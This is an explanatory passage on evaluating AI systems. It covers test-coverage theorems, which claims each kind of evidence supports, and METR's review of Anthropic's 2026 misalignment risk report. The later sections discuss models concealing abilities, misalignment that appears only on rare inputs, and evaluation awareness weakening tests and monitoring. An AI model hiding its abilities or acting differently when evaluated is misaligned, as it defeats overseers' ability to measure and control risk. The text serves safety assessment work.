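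The combined system satisfies every *training* requirement with high probability, provided that some single model could satisfy them all by a margin and each round of training comes close to the best possible result. With 100 requirements, an average improvement of 0.1 over the limits in every round and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem requires about 24,000 rounds. Fewer might be enough in practice, but each round trains a whole model. The guarantee also covers only the average over the random choice of model. If up to 10 per cent of answers to red squares may be wrong, a collection in which one model in twenty gets all of them wrong could satisfy that requirement.

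Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when success on the training requirements will extend to new ones. The testing theorem can show that it has done so for a particular system, but does not predict it. They also leave open how to build a collection of requirements that represents what people want. Hundreds of requirements about red circles of slightly different sizes would add almost nothing. If only one in a thousand requirements is about red squares, there is a 55 per cent chance that none of the 600 tests will include it. If the collection has no such requirement, a system that follows colour can pass every possible test. The problem of the support then applies to requirements instead of inputs. This is still progress, because people can read and criticise a list of requirements more easily than a distribution over pictures. An AI system could help write the list, but it might miss the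 same things as the system under test.

### Which claims each kind of evidence supports

Engineers often want to report that a network "detects circles", but their evidence usually supports something narrower. The examples in this table use random samples and 95 per cent confidence:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No errors on 30,000 new training-like pictures | At most about 1 in 10,000 such pictures gets a wrong answer | Which property the network tracks |
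| Repainting 300 red circles blue never changes the answer | For at most about 1 per cent of such circles would repainting change the answer | Whether colour matters for squares, and which other cues matter |
| Right answers to 300 red squares and 300 blue circles | Shape predicts the answers to at least about 99 per cent of each kind | Other cues that go with shape in these pictures |

Good performance on training-like inputs supports a forecast about performance on similar inputs, and engineers can use the deployment limit to extend that forecast if they have a reason to trust a value of B. A test of a named cue supports a claim about that cue under the conditions of the test. The "red or a circle" rule would also produce the repainting result in the table, so that result does not show that the system ignores colour in general.

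The claim "it detects circles" covers pictures that nobody has tried. To support it, engineers need to test the serious rival explanations and give a reason to think they have listed them all. Experience with other networks of the same design and knowledge of the network's structure can each provide part of that reason. If the reasons are insufficient, the engineers can instead report which rivals they excluded and what kinds of picture they used. "It classified figures by shape when colour and shape conflicted, in drawings with plain backgrounds" is less impressive than "it detects circles", but it is much more useful to a buyer who plans to use photographs, because it specifies the kind of picture tested.

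### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies need to judge whether a powerful model could cause a catastrophe even when they have not identified its target. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely to be present throughout a model's behaviour. For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, it argues that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

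Separating pervasive from context-dependent misalignment is sensible because ordinary tests have a good chance of exposing a target that leads to bad behaviour nearly everywhere, but may never expose one that differs from the intended target only on rare inputs. To argue against pervasive misalignment, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad results, the training these models received and its alignment tests. Together, these different kinds of evidence can support a stronger conclusion than any one alone, but only if they don't share a weakness. Three checks that each miss one bad model in five would together miss one in 125 if their failures were independent, but still one in five if they all missed the same ones.

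METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already reviewed Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, in March. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from that model was very low, partly because the public had used it for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence about ordinary use, whatever the model was pursuing. The main disagreement was over the alignment tests. METR thought evaluation awareness might make them less sensitive than Anthropic supposed.

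In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

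The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during that process.

Jurkovic and colleagues can consistently accept the conclusion about risk without accepting that the model is aligned, because a model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan poses little risk of doing so whatever its target is. But this reason for expecting little risk becomes weaker as models improve, and it depends on measuring their abilities correctly. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own argument that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow.
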